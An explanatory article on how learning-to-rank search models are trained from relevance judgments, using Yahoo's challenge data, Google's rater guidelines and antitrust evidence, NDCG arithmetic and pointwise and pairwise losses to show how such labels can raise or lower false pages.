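# Learning to rank from relevance judgments, and how it can raise or lower misinformation in search results

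## What a ranking model does and what it learns from

Learning to rank is a branch of machine learning that search engines use to order their results. The training data consists of a large set of queries, a batch of pages for each query, and a grade for how well each page answers the query. These grades are called relevance judgments, or labels, and they come from paid raters, users' clicks, and language models. A training program fits a function, called the ranking model or ranker, to the labels. The ranker takes a query and a page and returns a score, and the engine shows pages in order of score, highest first.

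A relevance label doesn't record whether the page's answer is true. A page can answer a query very directly and still contain misinformation, meaning a claim that is false by the best available evidence, whether or not its author meant to deceive. So a ranker trained on these labels can move false pages up or down, depending on what the raters rewarded and which pages exist for the query. For example, antibiotics can't cure a cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, but the page that answers "can antibiotics cure a cold" most bluntly may be one that promises a cure.

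### From query to results page

Most of a search engine's work happens before anyone types a query. The court's opinion in *United States v. Google* (2024), the antitrust case over Google's search business, gives a greatly simplified account of the steps. A program called a crawler copies the pages on a list of websites, follows their links, and copies the linked pages too. It keeps going back because the web keeps changing. The engine stores the copies in an index. An inverted index, like the index at the back of a book, lists the pages that contain each word, so the engine can find pages with both "antibiotics" and "cold" by comparing two lists. A page missing from the index can't appear in the results, however good it is.

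When the query arrives, the engine corrects its spelling, adds synonyms and retrieves candidates. According to the opinion, the index holds hundreds of billions of the world's trillions of pages, retrieval cuts these to tens of thousands for a given query, the engine scores several hundred of those in detail, and the user sees the top ten or so. The engine works in stages because an accurate model is too slow to run on everything. Google engineer Pandu Nayak testified that machine learning is used after the cut to several hundred, Search Engine Land reported.

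That last phase is an example of re-ranking. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) defines a re-ranker as a model that takes a list of candidates and returns the same candidates in a new order. A re-ranker therefore can't add a page that retrieval missed. Google appears to reorder results more than once. In *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a U.S. Department of Justice trial exhibit, Nayak told lawyers and an expert witness that Google combines over 100 raw signals into a single score, and that components nicknamed "twiddlers" re-rank results the engine has already selected.

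### Formulas written by hand

For decades people wrote the scoring function themselves. The best-known example is BM25, which dates from 1994, and Nayak described Google's traditional ranking as being in its style. For each query word that appears on the page, BM25 adds this amount to the page's score:

IDF × TF × (k1 + 1) / (TF + k1 × (1 − b + b × page length / average length))

TF, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs on the page. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. The version in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of pages to the number that contain the word, so "antibiotics" counts for far more than "can". The other two symbols are parameters that an engineer sets. The parameter k1 controls how quickly the effect of repetition levels off. With k1 at 1.2 and a page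 of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.375 and ten by about 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The parameter b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long pages, which contain more of every word.

BM25 matches words without taking their meaning into account. "Antibiotics cure a cold" and "antibiotics do not cure a cold" contain the same query words the same number of times, so two pages built around those sentences get nearly the same score. A page on "antibacterial drugs and rhinovirus infection" shares no words with the query, so it scores zero unless the engine has added synonyms. Modern neural rankers can tell the two sentences apart, but which one they rank higher depends on the labels they learned from.

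Lin and colleagues trace the idea of ranked results to around 1960. Before that, librarians assigned subject terms to each text, and a search returned all the matches in no particular order. Luhn proposed weighting words by their frequency in 1958, and two years later Maron and Kuhns described a list of documents ordered by how likely they were to satisfy the user. Later work on word weights led to BM25. Researchers began fitting ranking functions to labelled examples in the late 1980s, but the method only became popular with the web, whose search engines had enormous logs of user behaviour to learn from. By the early 2010s, the favoured models were large collections of decision trees. Neural networks followed, and in January 2019 Nogueira and Cho applied BERT, a language model Google had released three months earlier, to a Microsoft test built from Bing questions. The score was the average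 of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. BERT scored 0.359, compared with 0.281 for the best earlier entry. Google and Microsoft both announced that year that they had put such models into live search. According to Nayak, by January 2025 Google was rethinking its entire search system, with a more prominent role for large language models.

### What a training example contains

Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, describe data that Yahoo used to train its own search engine and released for a competition in 2010. Each example consists of a query, a page and a grade from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). The page is represented by a list of numbers, called features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A line of the file might begin `3 qid:17 1:0.62 2:0.05`, meaning grade 3, query number 17, a first feature of 0.62 and a second of 0.05. Hundreds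 more features would follow on the same line.

The largest family of features measures how well the query's words match the page's. A BM25-type score is one of these features, so the old formula is still an input, and training determines its weight. Other families cover links to and from the page, how often users clicked on it and how long they stayed, its length and age, and the output of classifiers for things like spam and quality, but no family on the list measures whether the page's claims are true.

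Yahoo kept the queries, web addresses and meanings of the features secret to avoid helping competitors. More than a thousand teams registered anyway, and those that took part trained good rankers on pages they could not read. Rankers based on BERT do process the text itself, but they are still trained to match the relevance grades.

The distinction between hand-written and learned ranking is less clear inside a company than in a textbook. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim described almost every Google signal as "hand-crafted", so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. For most of these signals, though, hand-crafting means running a regression on page content, clicks and raters' labels and then choosing thresholds. The more fully learned components also learn from labels. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported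 that one of these, RankEmbed BERT, is trained on 70 days of search logs plus raters' scores.

### Relevance, credibility and correctness

Relevance is a relation between a page and what a particular person wants to know. Lin and colleagues insist that it is an opinion, so there is no true value for a rater to find. They distinguish pages that are topically relevant (about the right subject), cognitively relevant (understandable to the reader) and situationally relevant (helpful with the problem at hand). Researchers who measure search quality mostly mean topical relevance. A false page about antibiotics can be relevant in that sense, though it is arguably not situationally relevant, since it doesn't help anyone get over a cold.

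Recent instructions for judging relevance explicitly separate it from truth or quality. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), the task is to find documents that bear on a scientific claim. A document counts as relevant if it supports, contradicts or qualifies the claim, whether or not the claim is true. This is sensible for a fact-checker, who needs evidence on both sides. The language-model prompt in *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) defines a relevant document as one that would satisfy the user's information need, and includes a warning not to confuse relevance with document quality. A document that gives a wrong answer could meet this definition, since a reader can be satisfied with an answer without knowing it is wrong.

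Correctness is whether a page's claims are true by the best available evidence. Credibility is how trustworthy the page or its source appears to be, and it is much easier for a search engine to estimate. Google scores it separately from topicality, which is how well a page matches the query. Kim described the page-quality score, Q*, as "the notion of trustworthiness", and said that it is largely static and depends more on the site than on the query. A score like that will help on average if trustworthy sites are right more often, but it can't detect that a page on a hospital's website is outdated or raise an obscure blog's ranking for being right.

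Google has encountered the difference between relevance and truth in practice. Nayak recalled reports that its search engine returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top link for "did the Holocaust occur". The page was false, though presumably on topic. By Nayak's account, Google then changed its ranking so that reliable results came first.

Some researchers now score the properties separately, departing from the standard set-up in which each page has one label, for relevance. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) has separate dimensions for relevance, "authenticity" (whether the stated facts match the real world) and quality, which here means only clear presentation, unlike Google's Q*. *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG* (2025) computes a topicality score and a factual-accuracy score for each health page and adds them with adjustable weights. The accuracy score, which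 its designers call an approximation, measures how closely the page agrees with a text generated from scientific evidence.

### Scoring a ranking

To compare rankers, or to train one, engineers need a number for how good an ordering is. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, started from two observations: highly relevant pages are worth more than marginal ones, and a page is worth less the further down it sits, because fewer users will get to it. Their measure, discounted cumulative gain or DCG, adds up the value of each page after shrinking it according to rank. The form now usual in web search, and the one Yahoo used, is:

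DCG = the sum, over all ranks, of (2^label − 1) / log2(1 + rank)

The numerator is the gain. Labels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give gains of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so the highest grades dominate. The denominator is the discount, which is 1 at the first rank, about 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third. Raw DCG values aren't comparable between queries, because some queries have many good pages and others have hardly any. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides DCG by the highest value any ordering of the labelled pages could reach. It runs from 0 to 1, and engineers average it over many queries.

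On Yahoo's test set of 6,983 queries, ranking by a BM25-type feature alone gave an NDCG of 0.732, and ranking with a learned collection of decision trees gave 0.790. People in this field compete over differences of a few hundredths.

The labels used to calculate such numbers never cover every page. For each query, Yahoo's editors graded the top five results from several engines, an average of 24 pages. Liu notes that when a ranker returns an ungraded page, the common practice is to count it as irrelevant. An accurate page that no existing engine had surfaced would therefore get no credit.

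### The antibiotics example

Suppose the query is "can antibiotics cure a cold" and there are four pages. The last column shows the scores from an untrained model.

| Page | Content | Label | Gain | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A false "yes" in the title | 3 | 7 | 1.0 |
| B | A medical review, with the correct "no" in its last paragraph | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| C | A general page on colds | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
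| D | Off topic | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The labels reward directness and ignore truth. A gets the 3 because its answer is impossible to miss, and B loses a grade because the reader has to dig. (Under Yahoo's guidelines nothing here could get a 4, which editors kept for queries that name a particular site.)

The order A, B, C, D follows the labels exactly. Its DCG is 7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 + 0, or 9.393, which is the highest possible, so its NDCG is 1. The untrained model happens to put the medical review first. Its order, B, A, C, D, has a DCG of 3 + 7/1.585 + 1/2 + 0, or 7.917, and dividing by 9.393 gives an NDCG of 0.843. Putting the true page first therefore lowers NDCG by 0.157. A ranker that lost that much on every query would lose nearly three times what Yahoo's decision trees gained over text matching.

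Stronger action against the false page lowers NDCG further. Moving A to the bottom, below even the off-topic page, lowers it to 0.708. Removing A from the results lowers it to 0.387, because the best possible value still includes the 7 points A would have earned at the top.

This depends partly on the formula. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally used the plain label as the gain and, with logarithms to base 2, applied no discount until the third rank. In that version, the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D have the same total. The labels matter far more. If a rater had noticed the false claim and given A a 0, the usual formula would give the untrained order an NDCG of 0.964 and the order with A on top 0.659. The same arithmetic would then push the ranker towards the medical review.

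The four pages and their labels are invented, but they show that a ranker can improve by the standard measure while moving a false page above a true one. Evidence from real queries is needed to tell how often the false page is also the more direct one and the rater doesn't penalize its false claim.

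## How people judge relevance, and how Google uses their scores

A rater can lower a page's score for a false claim only if the rater is given the page, is told to penalize false claims, and has time to check. Yahoo has described how it chose pages for rating. Google publishes its instructions to raters, and an antitrust case has revealed part of how it uses their scores.

### How Yahoo made its labels

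The data Yahoo released in 2010 covers 36,251 queries and about 883,000 graded pages. Most of it comes from the United States and the rest from an Asian country that Yahoo did not name.

Yahoo began by drawing queries at random from its search logs. A popular query could be drawn many times, and Chapelle and Chang explain that Yahoo kept the duplicates as separate queries so that common searches would carry more weight. This suits a company trying to please the average user, but it also means that a rare health question has almost no influence on the ranker, even if a wrong answer to it does more harm than a poor answer to a popular query about a film star.

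The next step was pooling, a method Yahoo took from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups run their search systems on a shared set of queries. The organisers merge the top results from every system, remove duplicates and have people grade what is left. Yahoo pooled the top five pages from several of its own ranking functions and from competing search engines. Six systems would produce a pool of five pages if they all returned the same ones, and thirty if their results didn't overlap. Some of Yahoo's queries collected more than a hundred pages, typically hard queries where the engines disagreed and the results kept changing.

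Yahoo repeated the process each time it updated the data. In Chapelle and Chang's outline, a program goes through each search engine's top five results and sends a page to a professional editor only if it has no grade yet for that query. This avoids paying for the same judgment twice, but it also means that each grade is one editor's opinion and stays the same even if the page or medical advice changes.

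The editors used five grades, in these proportions:

| Grade | Value | US data | Asian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Fair | 1 | 50.2% | 35.8% |
| Good | 2 | 22.3% | 28.6% |
| Excellent | 3 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Perfect | 4 | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The grade "perfect" is only for queries that name a site, so the highest grade a page can get for a question like "can antibiotics cure a cold" is "excellent". The US data has slightly less than one excellent page per query on average. In the usual NDCG formula, an excellent page counts more than twice as much as a good one, so a ranking's score depends heavily on which page, if any, the editor grades excellent.

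Yahoo gave its editors written guidelines, mainly to reduce disagreement between them. But editors can agree on a page's rating without anyone having checked its claims. Yahoo withheld the queries and web addresses, so nobody outside the company can find out how many of the pages rated excellent were false.

Pages that nobody judged are missing from the training data, but the finished ranker still scores them by applying what it learned from the graded pages. If it lifts an ungraded page into the top five, the next update sends that page to an editor. This fills some of the gaps in Yahoo's data, but an accurate page that sits at rank six in every engine never gets a grade. Justin Zobel examined the same problem in TREC's data in 1998 and concluded that pooling had probably missed many relevant documents, although comparisons between systems still looked reliable.

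### When judges disagree

Yahoo's data has only one grade per page, so it can't show how often a second editor would have chosen a different grade. The classic study of such disagreement is Ellen Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Voorhees worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC. She had two more assessors judge documents that a first assessor had already marked relevant or not relevant.

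She measured agreement as overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. The overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49, depending on the pair of assessors, so they agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either one called relevant. For all three assessors together, the overlap was 0.30.

Even when assessors disagree, their judgments can still be used to compare search systems. Voorhees re-scored competing systems with different combinations of the assessors' judgments and compared the resulting rankings. The average correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical) was about 0.94, which means that only around 3% of the pairs of systems swapped places. The order mostly holds because a strict assessor lowers every system's score. But systems with nearly equal scores can still swap places,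 and rankers often differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

The reassurance covers only disagreements that don't favour any particular system. A mistake that all the assessors share doesn't average out, and a study of agreement can't detect it. If every assessor believed that antibiotics cure colds, for example, they would agree in giving high scores to pages that make this false claim.

Disagreement among raters affects training differently from evaluation, as the four invented pages from the antibiotics example illustrate. Page A, which answers with a blunt, false "yes", gets a 3 from a rater who misses the false claim and a 0 from one who catches it. Page B, the medical review, gets a 2 from everybody. Suppose there are many queries like this one, each with a single rater, and the ranker cannot tell a true blunt answer from a false one. Putting pages like A above pages like B gives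 a higher average NDCG only if at least about two-thirds of the raters miss the claim. With plain DCG, which omits the normalising step, 43% is enough. The false page can therefore rank higher under DCG even when most raters catch the claim, because a 3 counts for so much more than a 2.

So the share of raters who catch a false claim matters a good deal. It depends on what their employer asks of them and on their working conditions.

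### What Google asks its raters to do

Google's manual for raters is public, and the latest edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), it was still current in October 2026. In November 2023 Google put the number of raters at about 16,000: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America. Outside contractors employ all of them. Google expects them to study the manual and pass a test on it before they start.

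Raters use two scales. One, Needs Met, measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query. Its five grades are Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. To choose a grade, the rater first works out what the person probably wants, such as a fact, a particular website or a place to visit. Google simplified the definitions of the Needs Met grades in November 2023 (Tucker, 2023).

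The Page Quality rating measures how well a page achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest with half-steps. Raters give Lowest to any page with a harmful or deceptive purpose. For other pages, they consider the main content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and what Google calls E-E-A-T (experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust).

Needs Met is close to what researchers mean by relevance, while Page Quality mostly measures credibility. Rijo points out that an excellent page can fail on Needs Met by answering the wrong question. Conversely, the antibiotics page with the false "yes" answers the right question but deserves a very low Page Quality rating. Google devotes a section of the manual to how the two scales relate.

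Google's Page Quality standard is stricter for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. These are topics where bad information could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, or the welfare of society. Google's examples include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money and who can vote. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, the September 2025 edition of the guidelines widened the civic category, which now explicitly mentions election and voting information.

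Google treats YMYL as a spectrum. When to go to the emergency room is clearly a YMYL topic, how often to replace a toothbrush may be one, and how often to wash jeans is not. For doubtful cases, Google suggests asking whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm, which points towards YMYL, and whether most people would be content to ask a friend, which points away from it. The antibiotics query is hard to classify because the answer to both questions could be yes. Many people ask a friend what to take for a cold, but unnecessary antibiotics can have side effects and they contribute to antibiotic resistance, so two careful raters could easily apply different standards to the same page.

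In its manual, Google lists "harmfully misleading information" among the grounds for a Lowest grade and warns that on some topics even mild inaccuracies could cause significant harm. Rijo reports that in March 2024 Google made significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page. These instructions go well beyond what Chapelle and Chang describe at Yahoo. A Google rater who recognises that the antibiotics page is false has clear grounds for giving it a very low quality grade.

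Recognising it is harder. Much of the research Google asks raters to do is about the source: who runs the site, who wrote the page and what independent sources think of them. If what the site says about itself conflicts with what reputable outsiders report, the rater should believe the outsiders. A person with no medical training can do this, and it will catch many bad pages. But it has the same weakness as Google's Q* score, because the rater is judging the source and not the claim. Google also tells raters to put aside their own opinions and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. That makes sense for a query like "football", but local opinion about a medicine can be wrong.

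### Whether a rater has time to check a medical claim

The best evidence on working conditions comes from groups with a stake in the matter. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents included search raters but also people who train and test other AI products. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents got paid for such waiting.

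Many of these workers receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who did felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. These are workers' opinions, and a union survey may attract people with complaints, so the percentages probably shouldn't be applied to Google's 16,000 raters. But they suggest that some raters have to choose between checking a claim and finishing on time.

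Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises a September 2025 *Guardian* investigation into the people who rate and edit Google's AI-written answers. GlobalLogic, a contractor, paid them $16 to $21 an hour. One worker described pressure to go faster while she handled material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone newly diagnosed searching for the text she was editing. Search raters grade web pages instead, but they face the same difficulty when they get a page about chemotherapy.

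Some claims take raters longer to check than others. Anyone who searches for whether antibiotics work on colds will find within a minute or so that public health agencies agree. But a specialist might want to read several trials before judging whether one chemotherapy schedule is better than another for a particular stage of bladder cancer. A hurried rater without medical training will probably rely on the site's reputation. Labels made this way should distinguish a cancer institute from a seller of miracle cures fairly well, but they should be much worse at distinguishing between two respectable-looking pages that disagree.

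### How Google uses the grades

Google uses the grades to measure how well its search engine works. It combines raters' scores for individual results into a score for each query, then averages the query scores over a large sample. Google calls this average information satisfaction, or IS, and it runs from 0 to 100. According to Rijo, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice-president of search, testified in October 2023 that losing Wikipedia altogether would lower IS by about half a point.

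By that comparison, a few dangerous results would barely change IS. If IS is a plain average over queries, and one query in a thousand goes from a perfect score to zero, the total falls by 0.1, a fifth of the loss from removing Wikipedia. Google could still notice the problem by looking at health queries separately.

Google also has raters compare results from the current engine side by side with results from a version under test, according to its overview of the guidelines. Google ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 other search quality tests, and made 4,781 changes to search that year. In a 2020 post, it reported 62,937 side-by-side experiments and 383,605 tests for 2019. Raters' preferences therefore inform thousands of decisions about how the engine works, even before any model learns from them.

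Google's public statements have been hardest to follow on whether its models learn from raters' scores. In the 2020 post, Google wrote that it does not assign ratings to pages to decide how well they rank, arguing that people could never keep up with hundreds of billions of pages. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google on search, also said on Twitter that August that the ratings are not used to rank the individual pages that raters see. He had earlier compared raters to diners filling in feedback cards. Haynes, a search consultant, writes that Google used to deny outright that it trained its ranking models on rater data, and that there are signs this has changed.

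The September 2025 ruling on remedies in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC* supports her suspicion. Judge Mehta (2025) found that two of Google's ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, rely on two main sources of training data. One is a percentage of 70 days of search logs, with the figure redacted in the public text. The other is the scores from human raters that Google also uses to measure the quality of its results.

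Nayak's account of the logs differs from Mehta's. In the January 2025 call, whose notes are now a U.S. Department of Justice trial exhibit, Nayak said that Google had trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of search data. He may have been describing the original model and Mehta the later one. The period may also have changed over time, since Nayak said that Google has been training its models on less and less data, and gave 90 and 60 days as examples. Neither document resolves the difference. In the redacted notes, Nayak mentions only search data as training material, so the evidence that RankEmbed was also trained on raters' scores comes from Mehta's finding. HJ Kim explained in a separate call that raters' labels also help to set most of Google's hand-crafted signals.

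### Whether both accounts can be true

RankEmbed turns the query into a list of numbers and does the same for each page. To score a page, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training adjusts how the model produces the lists so that pages with good labels get higher scores. After training, the model applies the same calculation to every page, including the billions that no rater has seen, without looking up what a rater thought of the page.

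To see what follows from this, suppose a much simpler ranker has only two features, text match and directness. It multiplies directness by a weight and adds the result to text match. Raters have graded many pages, including page A, and have tended to prefer direct answers, so training raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.6. Nobody has rated pages B and E. The numbers are invented.

| Page | Text match | Directness | Score before | Score after |
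|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rated) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.250 | 1.340 |
| B (unrated) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.325 | 1.390 |
| E (unrated) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.300 | 1.400 |

Page A stays third. Page E, which no rater opened, moves above B because it resembles the pages that raters liked. So a rating can help train the model without changing the rated page's position, and Google's statements about individual pages are compatible with Mehta's finding.

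Google's manual assures raters that no single rating can cause a specific page to move up or down. In practice, this is compatible with using ratings as training data. Removing one rating from the training data would change the model very slightly, which could reverse a near-tie somewhere, but one grade among so many will almost never have a visible effect. Google is therefore right to tell raters that they can't promote or bury a site. In the same passage, it acknowledges that ratings help to improve search engines by "providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results", which is a fair description of training data. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a first-hand account by a writer on search marketing, makes the same connection to machine learning and adds that raters don't get to see how Google uses their scores.

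A broader denial by Google is difficult to defend. Nine days after Mehta's ruling, a Google spokesperson responded to the *Guardian*'s investigation by saying that raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models", as Futurism reported. As a general account of what quality raters do, this conflicts with the court's finding, because raters' scores affect any model that relies on them as one of its two main sources of data. The statement could be true of the AI-answer raters in the *Guardian*'s story, or on a very narrow reading of "directly".

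For misinformation, the effect on pages that nobody rated matters more. If raters mark down miracle cures because the sites selling them have a bad reputation, a model can learn to recognise similar sites and lower thousands of them. It can also learn to favour blunt answers if raters reward them without checking, which will raise false pages that no rater saw. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank, which seems right if raters can follow them.

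It is unclear how well RankEmbed handles the unusual questions for which good pages may be scarce. Nayak said that the model is very fast and works well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. Mehta found that it had particularly helped Google with rare queries. Both could be right if the model improved on what came before but still makes many mistakes. Google's FastSearch, which is based mainly on RankEmbed, quickly finds pages for AI systems to use when writing answers. Nayak said that the Gemini app uses FastSearch, and Mehta noted that FastSearch's results are less reliable than those of the main search engine.

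Outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure how much the raters' scores contribute. Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors, at least twice, the search-log data behind RankEmbed, and the court entered its final judgment in December 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). But the government and the states had already conceded that Google did not have to share the raters' scores.

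## Learning from single pages and from pairs of pages

Engineers decide what counts as a mistake by choosing a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores fit the labels badly. Two search engines could therefore train on identical labels and end up with different rankers. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the loss. A pointwise loss uses the score of one page at a time, while a pairwise loss compares the scores of two pages for the same query. In the antibiotics example, training with either loss puts the false page first, but training with the pairwise loss also lowers the score of the medical review.

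### Predicting each page's grade

The simplest pointwise method treats the grade as a number to predict. The usual loss is the squared error, (label − score)², added up over every page in the training data. Page A, with the false "yes" in its title, has a label of 3 and an untrained score of 1.0, so its error is 2. Page B, the medical review, has a label of 2 and a score of 2.0, so its error is 0. A training step moves each score in proportion to its error, so A's score rises and B's stays the same. In a real model the pages share parameters, so raising one score usually shifts the others a little. Page D's score also rises, although the page is off topic and already last, because its score of −1.0 is below its label of 0. If training could remove every error, A would finish on 3 and B on 2, so A would take first place from B even though B's score had not changed.

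Liu objects that grades are judgments of quality rather than measurements. Squared error treats the step from "fair" to "good" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", with no particular reason to think it is. It also penalises a score for being too high, even when the page deserves to be at the top. In favour of squared error, Liu cites a proof by Cossock and Zhang that it limits how far NDCG can fall below 1, so a model that predicts the grades well must also rank well.

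In *McRank*, Li, Burges and Wu avoided assuming equal steps between grades by treating the five grades as separate classes. Their model estimates the probability that a page belongs to each class, multiplies each grade by its probability, and adds the results to get the page's expected grade. A page with a 60% chance of a 3, a 30% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 0 would score 2.4. Ranking pages by their predicted class alone would leave many of them tied, and Li and colleagues warned that the order would be very unstable. On three sets of web search data, their method beat squared-error regression by between 0.4 and 1.1 points of NDCG, on a scale of 100.

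Plain classification ignores the order of the grades, so it penalizes mistaking an "excellent" page for a "bad" one no more than mistaking it for a "good" one. Ordinal methods take the order into account. Crammer and Singer introduced one such method, PRank, in *Pranking with Ranking*. The model gives each page a score, and a set of thresholds divides the range of scores into one interval per grade. When a page's score lands in the wrong interval, the algorithm moves the score and the thresholds on the wrong side of it towards each other. In the paper's example, grades run from 1 to 5 and an item's correct grade is 4, but its score falls below the lowest threshold, so the model predicts a 1. Three thresholds are on the wrong side of the score. The algorithm lowers each of them by one unit and raises the score by adding three times the item's features to the model's weights. The new prediction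 is 3, which is closer but still wrong.

Crammer and Singer tested PRank on film ratings, where it made smaller errors than both a regression method and a classification method. The benefit of using the order of the grades is less clear for web pages. When Li and colleagues added this order to their classifier, the only significant improvement was on artificial data.

### What a loss on single pages leaves out

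A pointwise loss can be lower for a model that ranks pages worse. Suppose pages A, B, C and D have labels 3, 2, 1 and 0. One model scores them at 2.4, 2.6, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 5, 4, 3 and 2. The total squared error is 0.72 for the first model and 16 for the second, but only the second puts the pages in the order of their labels. Li and colleagues give a similar example for classification. If a model puts every page one grade too low, all its predictions are wrong but its ranking is perfect. They saw this as a safety cushion, since a model can misclassify many pages and still rank them well.

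The loss also does not depend on where a page appears in the results. An error on a page at rank 200 adds as much to the loss as the same error at rank 1, so a large part of training may go toward reducing errors on pages that users never see.

Liu also objects that queries with many pages dominate the loss. A query with 120 pages adds ten times as many terms to the total as a query with 12, whereas NDCG counts each query once. In Yahoo's data, the extra weight would tend to go to the hard queries, because they had the most pages. That might help with obscure health questions, but only by accident, since the weight depends on how many different pages the engines returned.

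Pointwise methods have done well despite these faults. The decision trees that reached an NDCG of 0.790 on Yahoo's data were a regression method. Chapelle and Chang also tested Ranking SVM, a pairwise method, which reached 0.759. Their Ranking SVM could only add up weighted features, while trees can also learn how features interact, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Ranking SVM

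A pairwise method first turns grades into comparisons. The four antibiotics pages have four different labels, which gives six pairs: A above B, A above C, A above D, B above C, B above D and C above D. Comparisons can also come from search logs. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, proposed training on these logs instead of experts' judgments.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, set out how Ranking SVM learns from such pairs. The score is a weighted sum of the page's features. A therefore outranks B exactly when the weighted sum of their differences, feature by feature, is positive. That makes ranking a yes-or-no classification problem, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, can solve it. For a pair in which page i should be above page j, the loss is:

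max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j))

This is the hinge loss, where s_i and s_j are the two pages' scores. A should rank above B, but before training the difference in their scores is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1, so the loss is 2. The loss would be 1 if the pages were tied and 0 once A led by at least one point, when the pair would stop affecting training. The total loss also includes a penalty for large weights, because otherwise the model could create a one-point lead just by scaling up all its weights.

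Cao and colleagues found two problems with learning from pairs of documents. They used OHSUMED, a test collection with three grades: definitely relevant, partially relevant and irrelevant. Most documents had one of the two lower grades, so training focused mostly on separating partially relevant documents from irrelevant ones, which made the ranking worse at the top of the list. They also trained one model on two queries together, and it was close to the model for the query with more relevant documents.

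The imbalance between queries is worse for pairs than for single pages. Twelve pages make at most 66 pairs and 120 pages make at most 7,140, so a query with ten times the pages can have more than a hundred times the influence. Cao and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to pairs from queries that had few of them. To protect the top of the list, they also weighted each combination of grades by how much NDCG fell, on average, when they swapped two pages with those grades in a perfect ranking. The changes improved results on OHSUMED and on data from a commercial search engine.

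### RankNet

In 2004, Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began working together on a new ranker. According to *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective by Chris Burges, the company's existing system took several days to train a model on a cluster of computers. RankNet, a neural network, took a couple of hours on one machine and gave better results. It was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that Microsoft put into its search engine.

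Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, based RankNet on a probability. Given the scores of pages i and j, the model's probability that i belongs above j is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. A's score minus B's is −1, so the untrained model assigns a probability of 0.269 to A ranking above B, the correct order according to the labels.

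This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength and set its chance of beating another item to its share of their combined strength. If a page's strength is exp(score), A's strength is 2.72 and B's is 7.39, so A's chance of beating B is 2.72 / 10.11, which is again 0.269.

When the labels say that i belongs above j, RankNet's cost for the pair is −log P, or:

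log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

A scores one point below B, so the cost is 1.313. It would be 0.693 if they were tied and 0.049 if A led by three points. Training reduces the cost using its gradient, which is how fast the cost changes as each score changes. The gradient with respect to s_i is −1 / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j)), and the gradient with respect to s_j is the same size but positive. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it pushes page i's score up and page j's score down equally hard. The size of each push is 1 − P, the probability the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.731 for A and B.

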